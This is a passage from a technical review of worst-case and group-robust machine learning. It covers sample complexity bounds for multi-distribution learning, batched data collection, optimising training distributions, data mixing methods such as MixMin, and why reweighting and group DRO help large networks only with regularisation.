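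The guarantee covers the average over random choices, so a developer who keeps only one model may find it does badly on some domain. Chen and Lucier's team prove that finding a single good solution is NP-hard in general, even with a perfect oracle. Their proof uses the problem of choosing a fixed number of items from a list, where the average of two valid choices isn't itself a valid choice.

For losses that are convex in the predictions, such as cross-entropy, the developer can instead average the predictions of all T models, which gives the same guarantee without the random choice. Chen and Lucier's team tested this on handwritten digits with four sets of four image corruptions, treating each corruption as a domain. With 50 networks per set, picking one at random gave a worst-case cross-entropy between 1.25 and 1.31, while averaging their predictions gave between 0.19 and 0.34. Combining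 networks often lowers the loss anyway, so this gap doesn't show how much the changing weights contributed. The team tested that better by comparing these networks with ones trained on fixed equal weights, again picking one at random. Updating the weights gave a substantially lower worst-case loss on all four sets.

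## How many samples does a worst-case guarantee need?

The alternating algorithms draw new examples on demand. If people have to collect or label each example, the number of examples and the domains they come from matter.

### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose the domains have nothing in common, and the error on domain i after n_i examples is c_i/n_i, where a larger c_i means a harder domain. One extra example lowers this error by about c_i/n_i². The average error is lowest when an extra example would help every domain equally, which makes n_i proportional to √c_i. The worst-case error is lowest when all the errors are equal, which makes n_i proportional to c_i. With c = (1, 9) and 100 examples, the results are:

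| Split | Error on first domain | Error on second domain | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 25/75, best average | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10/90, best worst case | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Getting the error on every domain down to ε takes (c_1 + … + c_k)/ε examples, the same number as training a separate model for each domain, so any reduction in that number has to come from what the domains share.

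Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, trace this kind of allocation back to Jerzy Neyman's work on survey sampling in 1934. They add sharing to the formula by modelling the risk on group g as

σ_g²/n_g^p + τ_g²/n^q + δ_g.

The first term falls as the group's own examples increase, the second falls as the total number of examples n increases, and the third is a floor. For a fixed n, the split changes only the first term, so the other two don't affect which split gives the best average, but they do affect which gives the best worst case. A floor of 0.05 on the harder domain in the table would leave the best split for the average at 25/75 but move the best split for the worst case from 10/90 to about 7/93.

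Rolf's team varied the groups' shares in five datasets while keeping the training set the same size. The average loss barely changed over a wide middle range of splits, though the losses of individual groups could change considerably. A designer can therefore often help the worst group without raising the average loss much. Reweighting and group DRO helped most when one group was almost absent from the training set, and much less when the split was already good.

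Data from other groups can also reduce performance, which the formula doesn't allow for. In a collection of skin-lesion images, one study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, all of them benign. Leaving that study out raised performance on the other studies from 0.890 to 0.905, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A group also doesn't always benefit from more of its own data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) finds that how the data is split between groups is crucial in some cases but irrelevant in others, and proposes using the model's internal representations to predict when it matters.

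### Multi-distribution learning

Theorists study the possible savings under the name *multi-distribution learning*. An algorithm can draw labelled examples from k distributions, and it has to find a classifier whose worst-case error is, with high probability, at most

min_{h∈H} max_i R_i(h) + ε.

The *hypothesis class* H is the set of classifiers that the algorithm's output is compared with. Its *VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension* d is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For lines in the plane, d = 3, because lines can label the three corners of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot label any set of four points in all 16 ways.

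The number of examples needed depends on whether some classifier in H is perfect on every domain (the *realisable* case). Checking that an error rate is close to zero takes on the order of 1/ε examples, because a bad classifier soon makes a mistake. Telling an error rate of 25% from one of 25% + ε takes on the order of 1/ε² examples. The table leaves out constants and logarithms, and its numbers are for d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.05.

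| Setting | Realisable case | General case |
|---|---|---|
| One domain | d/ε = 20,000 | d/ε² = 400,000 |
| k domains, equal samples fixed in advance | dk/ε = 2 million | dk/ε² = 40 million |
| k domains, sampled on demand | (d + k)/ε = 22,000 | (d + k)/ε² = 440,000 |

Equal sampling needs many examples because nobody knows beforehand which domains are hard, so every domain must get as many as the hardest one needs. *On-demand sampling* avoids this by using the results so far to choose which domain to sample next. In the table, 100 domains then need only 10% more samples than one domain.

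Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues showed in *Collaborative PAC Learning* (2017) that such savings are possible in the realisable case. Their approach trains a classifier on an equal mixture of the domains until its average error is at most ε/2. At most half of the domains can then have an error above ε. Domains that pass a small test keep this classifier, and the next round trains only on those that failed. Since at least half pass each time, 100 domains take at most seven rounds. Each domain may end up with a different classifier, and learning a single shared one requires somewhat more samples.

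The general case is harder because the best classifier for a mixture may do worse on one domain in order to do better on others. In *Open Problem*, Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023) describe these trade-offs as the main difficulty. If each domain could have its own classifier, about (d + k)/ε² examples would be enough. They asked whether any algorithm for a shared classifier could match the lower bound that Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao had proved in *On-Demand Sampling*, which is also of order (d + k)/ε². Learning even one domain requires the d term, and the k term comes from having to measure the error on every domain.

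### Matching the lower bound

Two independent papers answered the question in December 2023. Both start from the game between model and weights, which takes on the order of (log k)/ε² rounds. Drawing a new training set of d/ε² examples in every round would bring the total to about d/ε⁴. With the numbers in the table, that is 160 million examples, four times as many as equal sampling needs.

Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning*, reuse training data by keeping one growing dataset. The number of examples from domain i is roughly (d + k)/ε² times the highest weight that domain has had so far, and the algorithm draws more only when some domain's weight reaches twice the level the dataset was built for. A dataset of this size is large enough to estimate the loss of every classifier in H on every mixture the algorithm may need, so the estimates stay accurate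 when examples are reused.

The total then depends on the sum of the domains' peak weights. This sum could be as large as k if each domain in turn received all the weight. In the earlier example with two quadratic risks, refitting to the worst domain gives both domains a peak weight of 1, for a sum of 2. Small steps give peaks of 0.5 and about 0.65, for a sum of about 1.15.

Most of the proof shows that the sum grows no faster than a power of a logarithm. For instance, a weight takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to climb from 1/8 to 1/4, and at most eight domains can have a weight of 1/8 or more at once. The run lasts only about (log k)/ε² rounds, so few domains can ever reach 1/4. The algorithm also needs fresh examples to measure the losses, but only about k per round, or k/ε² in all, ignoring logarithms.

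*The sample complexity of multi-distribution learning* (Peng, 2023) reduces the number of rounds instead. The game needs only about B²/ε² rounds if the domains' losses differ by at most B. To make B small, Peng takes an algorithm that needs (d + k)/ε⁴ samples and runs it in each round with the looser tolerance √ε, which takes (d + k)/ε² samples. This keeps every domain's loss below the target plus √ε. Peng then raises any loss below the target minus √ε to that value, so B is 2√ε and about 1/ε rounds are enough. The total falls to (d + k)/ε³ samples.

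Applying the improved algorithm recursively lowers the exponent from 3 to 8/3, then to 5/2, and so on towards 2. Rounding the losses up is safe only because an earlier step discards every classifier that does badly on any set of domains with at least half the weight. That earlier step can take exponential time, whereas Zhang and Zhan's method needs only ordinary training on weighted data.

The two results are more useful for comparing ways of sampling than as practical recipes. With the table's k and ε and a 5% chance of failure, the settings in Zhang and Zhan's paper require about 61 million rounds. The formulas also can't predict how many examples a large neural network needs, because its VC dimension is so high.

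#### The cost of checking

The k/ε² part can dominate even when learning itself is easy. Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026), in *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, study domains that share the same best classifier but have some wrong labels, with the chance of a wrong label always below a fixed level under one half. On a single domain, this noise hardly matters, and about d/ε examples are still enough. On k domains, the cost is of order

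d/ε + k·min(1/ε², d/ε),

even if each domain may have its own classifier. To confirm that a classifier is good on a domain where a quarter of the labels are wrong, the algorithm must either measure its error to within ε or learn that domain separately. With the table's numbers, this raises the cost from the 22,000 of the noiseless case to about 60,000. Once ε is below 1/d, sharing saves nothing beyond a constant factor.

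### Why the output is a random choice

Both December 2023 algorithms return a list of classifiers, and the user picks one at random for each prediction. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, show that this random choice can greatly reduce worst-case error. Suppose each of 100 domains consists of a single input with label 1, and each of 100 classifiers is wrong only on a different one of these inputs. Picking a classifier at random for each prediction gives a 1% error rate on every domain, while using any single classifier for all predictions gives a 100% error rate on one domain.

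Zhang and Zhan's team prove that a learner restricted to a single classifier from H can need on the order of dk/ε² examples, which cancels the benefit of on-demand sampling. A fixed classifier from outside H may still work. In the example, a majority vote of the 100 classifiers is right everywhere.

Larsen and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient algorithm can always find such a classifier, even when given the exact distributions. Their proof relies on the same input having different labels in different domains. If each input has the same label probabilities in every domain, and the number of possible inputs is finite, about k/ε² extra examples are enough to produce a fixed classifier. The method makes the random choice once for each input and keeps it, so that the errors average out over many inputs. Very common inputs need separate treatment.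 It is still an open question whether a fixed classifier can always be found from few samples given unlimited computing time.

With cross-entropy, averaging the predictions makes the random choice unnecessary.

### Collecting data in a few batches

On-demand sampling assumes that someone can keep collecting more data. *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao, 2025) counts the rounds of collection, where the algorithm must request all of a round's samples before seeing any of them.

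In the realisable case, they give an algorithm that uses r rounds and about

(k^(2/r)·d + k)/ε

examples. Each round raises the weights of the domains where the latest classifier failed, and the final prediction is a majority vote of all r classifiers. They also prove that any r-round algorithm needs at least about d·k^(1/r) examples in the worst case, so the dependence on k is right up to a factor of two in the exponent. A refined version needs only three rounds to get the cost down to about (d√k + k)/ε. With 100 domains, that is roughly a tenth of the cost of a single round.

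The lower bound comes from domains that differ widely in difficulty. Suppose that of 100 domains, 89 need 100 examples each, ten need 1,000 each, and one needs 10,000. Data from one domain doesn't help with another, and a sample too small to learn a domain doesn't show how many more examples that domain needs.

| Rounds | Plan | Total examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 from every domain | 1,000,000 |
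| 2 | 1,000 from every domain, then 9,000 more from the one still failing | 109,000 |
| 3 | 100 from every domain, 900 more from the 11 still failing, then 9,000 more from the last | 28,900 |

The three-round plan uses no more data than a collector who knew the difficulties from the start would use. With two rounds, the collector has to skip a step. The alternative, starting with 100 samples from every domain and then bringing all 11 failing domains up to 10,000, takes even more data, at 118,900 samples.

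For the general case, Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao modify the method of Zhang and Zhan's team to collect somewhat more data than the current weights require. The algorithm then collects more only when the weights change too much for the data it already has. This keeps the total number of samples near (d + k)/ε² and takes about √k rounds, up to logarithmic factors. For 100 domains and ε = 0.05, √k is 10, while (log k)/ε² is about 1,800.

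Using only a few rounds would require a different kind of algorithm. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao study methods that use their data only to train on mixtures and measure losses, and that also find a hardest mixture. When ε is small compared with 1/k, the number of rounds these methods need grows as a power of k, unless they collect far more data. In the hard cases, they can identify the important domains only one at a time, each after the previous one has enough weight. Peng's algorithm might avoid this limit because it also uses data to discard classifiers, but in its current form it takes many rounds.

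A team that can collect labels in only three or four batches can still do well if one model can be almost perfect on every domain. It can start with a small batch split equally across the domains, then collect more labels from those where the model still fails. If the domains conflict or their labels are noisy, no known method guarantees the lowest sample count in so few batches. The team can then take large samples of equal size from every domain, or use a first batch to predict how each domain's error will fall with more data.

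Rolf and colleagues tried this kind of prediction on Goodreads book reviews, with history and fantasy as the two groups. They fitted their formula to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews per genre, then chose the split of a second batch that minimised the predicted worst-group loss. Over ten trials, this split gave a lower average worst-group loss than equal shares or the population's proportions, without raising the overall loss. But the recommended split varied greatly between pilot samples. The share for one genre ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a second batch of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for one of 40,000. Rolf's team advise particular caution when the second batch is much larger than the pilot.

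## How can the training distribution itself be designed?

Rolf's team could choose how many reviews to collect from each genre, but not what the reviews were like. Some designers can create the inputs too. An engineer who trains a neural network to imitate a slow physics simulator can run the simulator on any input and use the output as the label. Others have fixed sources that differ from the test distributions, such as general web text for a model that will answer science questions. Both situations lead to the bilevel problem. For a training distribution P and an average-case aim, it is

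min_P Σ_j q_j R(θ(P), Q_j), where θ(P) = argmin_θ R(θ, P).

### Why the gradient is costly

Trying candidate mixtures one at a time soon requires too many training runs. Seven sources with shares in steps of 10% allow 8,008 mixtures, and each needs its own run. A gradient would show how to adjust all the shares at once, but it depends on how the trained model changes with the training distribution.

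In the earlier one-parameter example with two quadratic risks, the trained model is θ = 2w − 1, so θ increases by 2 per unit of weight w. The same rate follows from the training gradient staying at zero as w changes. The gradient's derivative is −4 with respect to w and 2 with respect to θ, so θ changes at a rate of −(−4)/2 = 2.

With many parameters, the number in the denominator becomes the *Hessian*, a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, and the division becomes a system of linear equations. For a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries. In *Adaptive Training Distributions with Scalable Online Bilevel Optimization*, Grangier, Ablin and Hannun (2023) point out that a neural network's training loss has many minima, so θ(P) isn't a single well-defined model. The calculation also requires the loss to be convex near the minimum, which is hard to check.

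### An exact gradient for kernel models

In kernel regression, training only requires solving a linear system, and Guerra and colleagues use this to derive the gradient. Write f* for the true function, f for the trained model and κ for the kernel. They define an auxiliary function λ by a second linear system, the *adjoint equation*:

E_{u∼P} [ κ(·, u) λ(u) ] = Σ_j q_j E_{x∼Q_j} [ κ(·, x) (f*(x) − f(x)) ].

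The right-hand side collects the model's errors on the test distributions. Giving slightly more training weight to an input u then changes the test error in proportion to

(f(u) − f*(u)) · λ(u).

If this product is negative, correcting the model at u also corrects it on the test data. In the earlier x² example, training at the endpoints puts the line at 1, but x² averages 1/3 over the test inputs. If the designer fits only flat lines, λ is −2/3 everywhere. At u = 0, the line is too high by 1 and the product is −2/3, so labels there would help. At the endpoints, the line has no error, so the product is zero and more labels would not move the line.

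Guerra and colleagues' first algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw inputs from the current training distribution and label them.
2. Fit the kernel model.
3. Solve the adjoint equation for λ at the training inputs, using labelled samples from the test distributions.
4. Adjust the parameters of the training distribution, such as the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, to lower the test error.

The second and third steps use the same matrix, so the third adds little computation. The main weakness is that the gradient contains the model's error on its training data, so the search stops if the model fits every training label exactly. Guerra and colleagues say the method would probably fail for highly overparametrised models unless the designer computes the gradient on held-out data. In their experiments, they avoid the problem by penalising complicated functions, which keeps the model from fitting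 the labels exactly.

### Minimising an upper bound

Their second algorithm works with any kind of model, because it replaces the test error with an upper bound that doesn't require differentiating through training. The bound uses the Wasserstein distance W_1(P, Q), the smallest average distance that examples must move to turn P into Q, and the *Lipschitz constant* of a function, Lip(f), which is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in input that caused it. For any true function f* and model f,

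E_{x∼Q} |f*(x) − f(x)| ≤ E_{x∼P} |f*(x) − f(x)| + (Lip(f*) + Lip(f)) · W_1(P, Q).

The proof pairs each training input with the test input it moves to. Between these two inputs, the true function and the model can each change by at most its own Lipschitz constant times the distance. The difference between the function and the model therefore changes by at most the sum of these amounts, and averaging over the pairs gives the bound.

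In the earlier example of a flat line trained on the endpoints, the training error is zero. Between −1 and 1, x² has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the line has a constant of 0. Uniform inputs are on average 1/2 away from the nearer endpoint. The bound is therefore 1, compared with a true mean absolute error of 2/3. This improves on the divergence-based bound of Masiha and colleagues, which was infinite here.

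The algorithm uses a squared-error version of the bound, with a different Wasserstein distance and a factor that also grows with the size of the inputs. This version can be much looser. In the same example, it gives about 7.1, while the true squared error is 0.53.

Each round has two steps:

1. Train the model on the current distribution P.
2. Keep the model fixed and choose a new P that minimises the model's error on P plus the distance penalty, averaged over the test distributions.

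The second step favours inputs on which the current model is already accurate, which may seem backwards. Only the penalty keeps P near the test distributions. Guerra and colleagues assume a fixed upper limit on the model's Lipschitz constant to avoid recalculating it in each round.

#### What the convergence result guarantees

The objective provably never increases, because the training step lowers the first term without changing the penalty, and the next step minimises their sum over P. The proof assumes that both steps find exact minima, which neural network training doesn't ensure. Even with exact steps, the algorithm may miss the global minimum, and a model with a smaller bound may perform worse.

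A small example shows both problems. Test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1. The true function is zero except for a triangular bump from 0.4 to 0.6, with a height of 1 at its centre, so the function's Lipschitz constant is 10. The model predicts a single constant, and the designer can collect labels at only one input, a. With the absolute-error bound, the objective is the training error plus 10 times the average distance from a to the test inputs.

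The algorithm starts at a = 0, where the model learns to predict 0 and the objective is 5. The next step moves a to 0.4, the edge of the bump, where the objective is 2.6 (a = 0.6 would do equally well). The label at 0.4 is still 0, so the model doesn't change and the algorithm stops. The global minimum is 2.5, at a = 0.5. But a model trained there predicts 1 everywhere and has a mean error of 0.9, while the algorithm's model has a mean error of 0.1.

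The bound also can't account for the statistical benefits of mismatched training, such as the lower variance from measuring a line at its endpoints. With a single test distribution Q, choosing P = Q makes the penalty zero and the right-hand side equal to the model's true test error. By the inequality, no other P can make the right-hand side lower. If Q is among the candidates, the second step can therefore always choose Q, however few labels the designer has. The same holds for several test distributions if the designer applies the bound to their mixture. The algorithm is more useful when the designer can't sample from that mixture, for example because they can adjust only one setting of the input generator.

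Guerra and colleagues instead average the penalty over the separate test distributions. If the penalty dominates, the solution is close to their *Wasserstein barycentre*, the distribution with the smallest average squared distance to them. For two equally likely bell curves of the same width, centred at −2 and 2, the barycentre is a bell curve of that width centred at 0, whereas the mixture would have two humps. Guerra and colleagues argue that their solution is always at least as good as the barycentre, but they compare the values of upper bounds, so this doesn't guarantee a lower test error.

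### What a worst-case version would change

Both algorithms minimise average error over the test family. For worst-case error, the penalty in the bound would use the distance to the farthest test distribution instead of an average. If the test distributions are three bell curves of the same width, two centred at 0 and one at 9, the average squared distance is smallest when the training distribution is centred at 3, but the largest distance is smallest when it is centred at 4.5. Adding more test distributions at 0 wouldn't change the 4.5.

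In the kernel algorithm, the designer would replace the fixed q_j in the adjoint equation with weights concentrated on the test distribution where the current model does worst. The gradient can jump when the worst distribution changes, so gradual weight updates like those in group DRO would be a natural choice. Group DRO's convergence proof for convex losses wouldn't apply here, though, because the test error of a trained model isn't necessarily convex in the training distribution.

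The designer also has more reason to search for a training distribution when the aim is good worst-case performance. If the aim is good average performance, training on a distribution other than the test mixture can help only when data is limited. But the right proportions for the worst case are unknown even with unlimited data. Under the conditions given earlier for a fixed mixture, the designer would have to find the hardest mixture of the test distributions.

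### Tests on benchmark functions

Guerra and colleagues tested the kernel algorithm on standard benchmark functions with 10 Gaussian test distributions. The training distribution was a single Gaussian, and they optimised its mean and covariance over 1,000 steps. They then trained a model on 1,024 labels from the optimised distribution and compared it with models trained on the same number of labels from other distributions. A model that always predicts zero would have an error of 1.

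| True function | Optimised Gaussian | Mixture of test distributions | Barycentre | Starting Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol G, 2 inputs | 0.039 | 0.308 | 0.541 | 0.809 |
| Friedman 1, 5 inputs | 0.189 | 0.372 | 0.518 | 0.812 |
| Friedman 1, 8 inputs | 0.556 | 0.712 | 0.782 | 0.949 |
| Friedman 2, 4 inputs | 0.271 | 0.471 | 0.769 | 0.939 |
| Friedman 2, 5 inputs | 0.557 | 0.658 | 0.784 | 0.949 |
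| Sum of kernels, 10 inputs | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.021 | 0.030 |

The optimised Gaussian had the lowest error every time, but its lead almost disappeared in the last row, where the true function has the same form as the model. In the Friedman 1 tests, the search spread the training inputs out along the third coordinate, the only one that appears squared. The mixture and the barycentre don't depend on the true function, so neither did this.

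These comparisons leave out the labels used in the search. At 250 labels per step, a 1,000-step search uses 250,000 labels, or 244 times as many as the final training set. Guerra and colleagues describe the gains as "more modest" once they count these labels. A shorter search of 50 steps still uses 12,500 labels. After this search, the mixture of test distributions overtook the optimised Gaussian on two of the six problems as the final training set grew. With only one test distribution, training on it directly was often better when there was enough data.

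The search is easiest to justify if its labels are cheap or the designer can reuse the resulting distribution many times.

### Tests on physical systems

The newest version of the paper, retitled *Training data distribution optimization for scientific machine learning*, focuses on problems where a simulator supplies the labels. In one test, Guerra and colleagues trained four networks for electrical impedance tomography, each on voltage patterns from a different fixed, narrow frequency band, and tested them all on a range from π/2 to 7π. Average error ran from 79.6% for the lowest band to 6.6% for the band from 5π to 5.5π, which is somewhat above the centre of the range. A band at the centre gave 7.8%, and the highest band gave 13.2%. All four networks had errors below 9% on their own bands, so error on the training distribution was a poor guide to error across the full range.

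They tested the alternating algorithm on three other problems. The first was to predict the voltages at an object's boundary from the currents applied there. The algorithm could adjust only one frequency in the training inputs, and performance was measured on 64 test distributions. On average across 80 runs, both the objective and the test error fell over 10 rounds. But the search started at a frequency of 8π, while all the test frequencies were between −2π and 2π, so there was a lot of room for improvement. The Lipschitz constants were estimated as the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among sampled pairs of inputs. A sample can miss the steepest part of a function, so the objective may not have been a true upper bound.

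The second problem was *Darcy flow*, which describes how fluid moves through porous material. The network predicted the solution from a map of the material's conductivity. The algorithm adjusted one number, the mean of the logarithm of conductivity, to suit 20 test distributions. With 200 training examples per round, the error averaged over 13 runs settled at about 4%.

The third, on *radiative transport*, is more informative because it includes a model trained directly on the mixture of test distributions. The network learned how a material's scattering properties determine the density of particles passing through it. The algorithm moved each of 336 training inputs separately instead of adjusting one number. The table gives the test error before and after a single round for three values of the Knudsen number, which sets how freely the particles travel between collisions.

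| Knudsen number | Before | After one round | Trained on the test mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 8.9% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 9.1% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| 8 | 9.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The reduction of about 85% is large, but the starting inputs were almost identical, nearly uniform materials. Training on the test mixture gave a lower average error in all three cases, though the confidence intervals overlapped in the last two. Guerra and colleagues attribute this result to minimising an upper bound on the error instead of the error itself. The result also agrees with the argument above that the bound gives no reason to prefer another distribution when the test mixture is available.

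### When the bilevel problem becomes convex

A designer who has to blend existing sources can sometimes avoid the inner optimisation altogether. MixMin, from Thudi and colleagues, does this for a single target distribution T. It relies on the same fact as MixMax: with cross-entropy or squared error, and no covariate shift between sources, the best function for a mixture is the weighted average of the best functions for its sources. If the model can represent these functions, the bilevel problem reduces to

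min_w E_{(x,y)∼T} [ ℓ( Σ_i w_i f_i(x), y ) ],

where f_i is the best function for source i. The prediction is linear in w and the loss is convex in the prediction, so the problem is convex in w.

The two biased coins, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.4, can serve as sources. If the target coin has probability 0.6, the best weight on A is 0.4, which makes the model predict 0.6. If the target has probability 0.3, no mixture can match it, so MixMin puts all the weight on B. The loss is then 0.632, compared with 0.611 for a model trained on the target.

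Trained models only approximate the best function. Thudi and colleagues prove that if training on every mixture gives a function within ε of the best one for that mixture, then MixMin's weights give a target loss at most 2Cε above that of the best mixture, where C limits how quickly the target loss changes with the function. The factor of 2 arises because the approximation can understate the loss of MixMin's mixture by up to Cε and overstate the loss of the best mixture by the same amount.

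MixMin trains one low-compute proxy model per source and records its predictions on a sample from the target. It then adjusts the mixture weights as MixMax does. The developer trains the final model on the resulting mixture. For seven sources, this requires seven proxies instead of the 8,008 runs of the grid search.

For a language model with 410 million parameters, the proxies took 0.15% of the computation used for the final training run. The mixtures lowered the loss on four target datasets by 1% to 5%. Thudi and colleagues also found that weak proxies could give good weights even when an ensemble of those proxies predicted much less accurately than the retrained model. The 2Cε guarantee doesn't explain this, because it assumes MixMin starts from the best function for each source.

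MixMin could be adapted to several targets by minimising the highest of their losses. The maximum of several convex functions is also convex, so the problem would still be convex in w. With both coins as targets, this version gives A a weight of 0.2, the same as MixMax. This change is relatively easy only because the model is assumed to be expressive. A straight line fitted to a mixture isn't generally the weighted average of the lines fitted to its sources, because sources with more varied inputs have more influence on the slope.

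### Adjusting the distribution during training

Grangier and colleagues keep the bilevel problem but solve its inner part only approximately. They have a large general dataset and a small sample from one target, and can train the main model only once. A small second network assigns a weight to each general example, so examples from the same source can have different weights. They train the two networks together, updating the weights based on the current main model instead of a fully trained one.

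They compare three approximations to the compute-intensive gradient. *Differentiable data selection* (DDS) takes a trial training step on a weighted batch, measures the target loss, and adjusts the weighting network to lower it. For small steps, this favours examples whose gradients have a large dot product with the target's gradient. The stochastic bilevel algorithm SOBA stays closer to the exact formula. It keeps a running estimate of the solution to the Hessian system using Hessian-vector products, which take about as much compute as an ordinary gradient and don't require storing the Hessian.

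The third approximation, Anograd, replaces the dot product in DDS with the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so that examples don't gain weight merely because their gradients are large. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0), and two examples have gradients (1, 0) and (3, 4). The dot products are 1 and 3, so DDS gives more weight to the second example. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so Anograd gives more weight to the first, whose gradient points in the same direction as the target's.

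To save computation, the small network scores a large batch and the main model trains only on a selected part of it. Sampling examples in proportion to their weights would be unbiased, but Grangier and colleagues found that taking the highest-weighted examples worked better. The main model therefore doesn't exactly minimise the weighted loss in the bilevel problem.

The approach beat existing ways of adapting to a target in some, but not all, of their tests on language modelling, machine translation and image classification. They propose checking beforehand how well the gradients from the general and target data align, because this alignment correlated with whether gradient-based selection succeeded. All three approximations use the current model, and DDS and Anograd consider only the next step, so data that would help the final model but not the current one can receive too little weight.

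## Do worst-case weights help large neural networks?

Weighting domains changes a model by reducing errors in some domains while allowing more in others, but a large neural network may make no errors on its training data. If its loss is close to zero on every training example, its average loss and its worst-case loss across domains are both close to their minimum. Ordinary training and group DRO can therefore produce the same models. Those models can still perform very differently on new data, but the training loss can't be used to choose between them.

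The weights could still affect which of these models gradient descent finds. For linear classifiers, this influence fades as training goes on.

### Why the weights fade

Suppose a negative example lies at x = −1 and a positive example at x = 1. Logistic regression gives each input a score of ax + b. The boundary lies where the score is zero, at x = −b/a. The loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score times the label (−1 or 1). Once the boundary separates the two examples, scaling up a and b always lowers the loss, so the parameters grow without limit.

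For large m, the loss is roughly e^(−m), so multiplying it by 100 is like subtracting log 100 ≈ 4.6 from m. If the positive example has a weight of 100, b settles at about 2.3 while a keeps growing. The boundary is at −0.23 when a is 10 and at −0.023 when a is 100, and it approaches zero, as it would with equal weights. This limit is the *maximum-margin* classifier, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

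Getting close to the limit can take many steps. Here a grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so raising a from 10 to 100 takes about 10³⁹ times as many.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights fade in deep networks too. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a strong effect early on. After 1,000 epochs, though, there was no clear relation between the weights and the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test labels, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random seeds. (The first figure compares majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the randomness.)

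An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' effect. This fits the logistic example, where the effect fades only because *a* keeps growing. Batch normalisation also restored some of the effect, but dropout did not. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account of the fading in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extends the result to weights that change during training, as they do in group DRO. The argument is simplest for a linear model trained with squared error and with more parameters than examples. The gradient on each example is a multiple of that example's input, whatever its weight. So if the parameters start at zero, they always remain a linear combination of the training inputs. When the inputs are linearly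 independent, only one such combination fits every label, so the weights affect the path of training but not the final parameters.

For logistic regression on separable data, Zhai and colleagues prove that the classifier approaches the maximum-margin solution as long as every weight settles at a positive value. For very wide networks trained with squared error, they show that a mild L2 penalty changes little, because if the training loss still falls below ε, the predictions end up within about √ε of those from ordinary training. The weights matter only if the penalty is strong enough to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data. These results assume that training continues indefinitely and that the networks are wide enough to behave almost like linear models.

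### Group DRO needs regularisation

Sagawa and colleagues ran into this obstacle in 2019, on three classification tasks that later papers adopted as benchmarks. Each task has a shortcut that works for most training examples:

- **Waterbirds** shows birds against land or water, and the background usually matches the type of bird. Its smallest group, the one with 56 training images mentioned earlier, shows waterbirds on land.
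- **CelebA**, in this version, asks for hair colour, which is correlated with gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.
- **MultiNLI** asks whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" usually indicate a contradiction. Only 1,521 of the 206,175 training pairs contain such a word in the second sentence when it follows from the first.

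Each group is one combination of label and shortcut. Sagawa's team fine-tuned ResNet-50, a pretrained image network, and BERT, a pretrained language model. The table shows worst-group test accuracy in per cent, first for ERM, then for group DRO.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0 → 76.9 | 41.1 → 41.1 | 65.7 → 66.4 |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3 → 84.6 | 37.8 → 86.7 | No benefit over standard |
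| Early stopping | 6.7 → 86.0 | 25.0 → 88.3 | 66.0 → 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, every model classified at least 99% of its worst group's training examples correctly. Group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI, but it gained 17 points on Waterbirds. The choice of objective can matter even at perfect training accuracy, because the loss can still be above zero and these models were trained for a finite number of steps.

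The strong L2 penalty was 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual one and kept the models from fitting the training data perfectly. On Waterbirds, ERM then classified only 35.7% of its worst group's training images correctly, while group DRO classified 97.5% correctly. Early stopping also prevented a perfect fit. With early stopping, group DRO's average test accuracy was 0.6 to 2.8 points below ERM's.

ERM is a weak baseline in the last two rows, because the regularisation that helps group DRO can hurt ERM. Sagawa's team also tuned each method separately for worst-group accuracy on validation data, and added a method that samples every group equally.

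| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 | 47.8 | 66.4 |
| Equal sampling | 88.0 | 83.3 | 64.8 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 |

On the two image tasks, fixed equal weights gave most of group DRO's advantage over ERM. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did slightly worse than ERM.

The group DRO results in this second table also reflect the C/√n adjustment for small groups described earlier. Even with a strong L2 penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by only 1.1 points. If C is too large, accuracy improves in the small groups but falls in the large ones.

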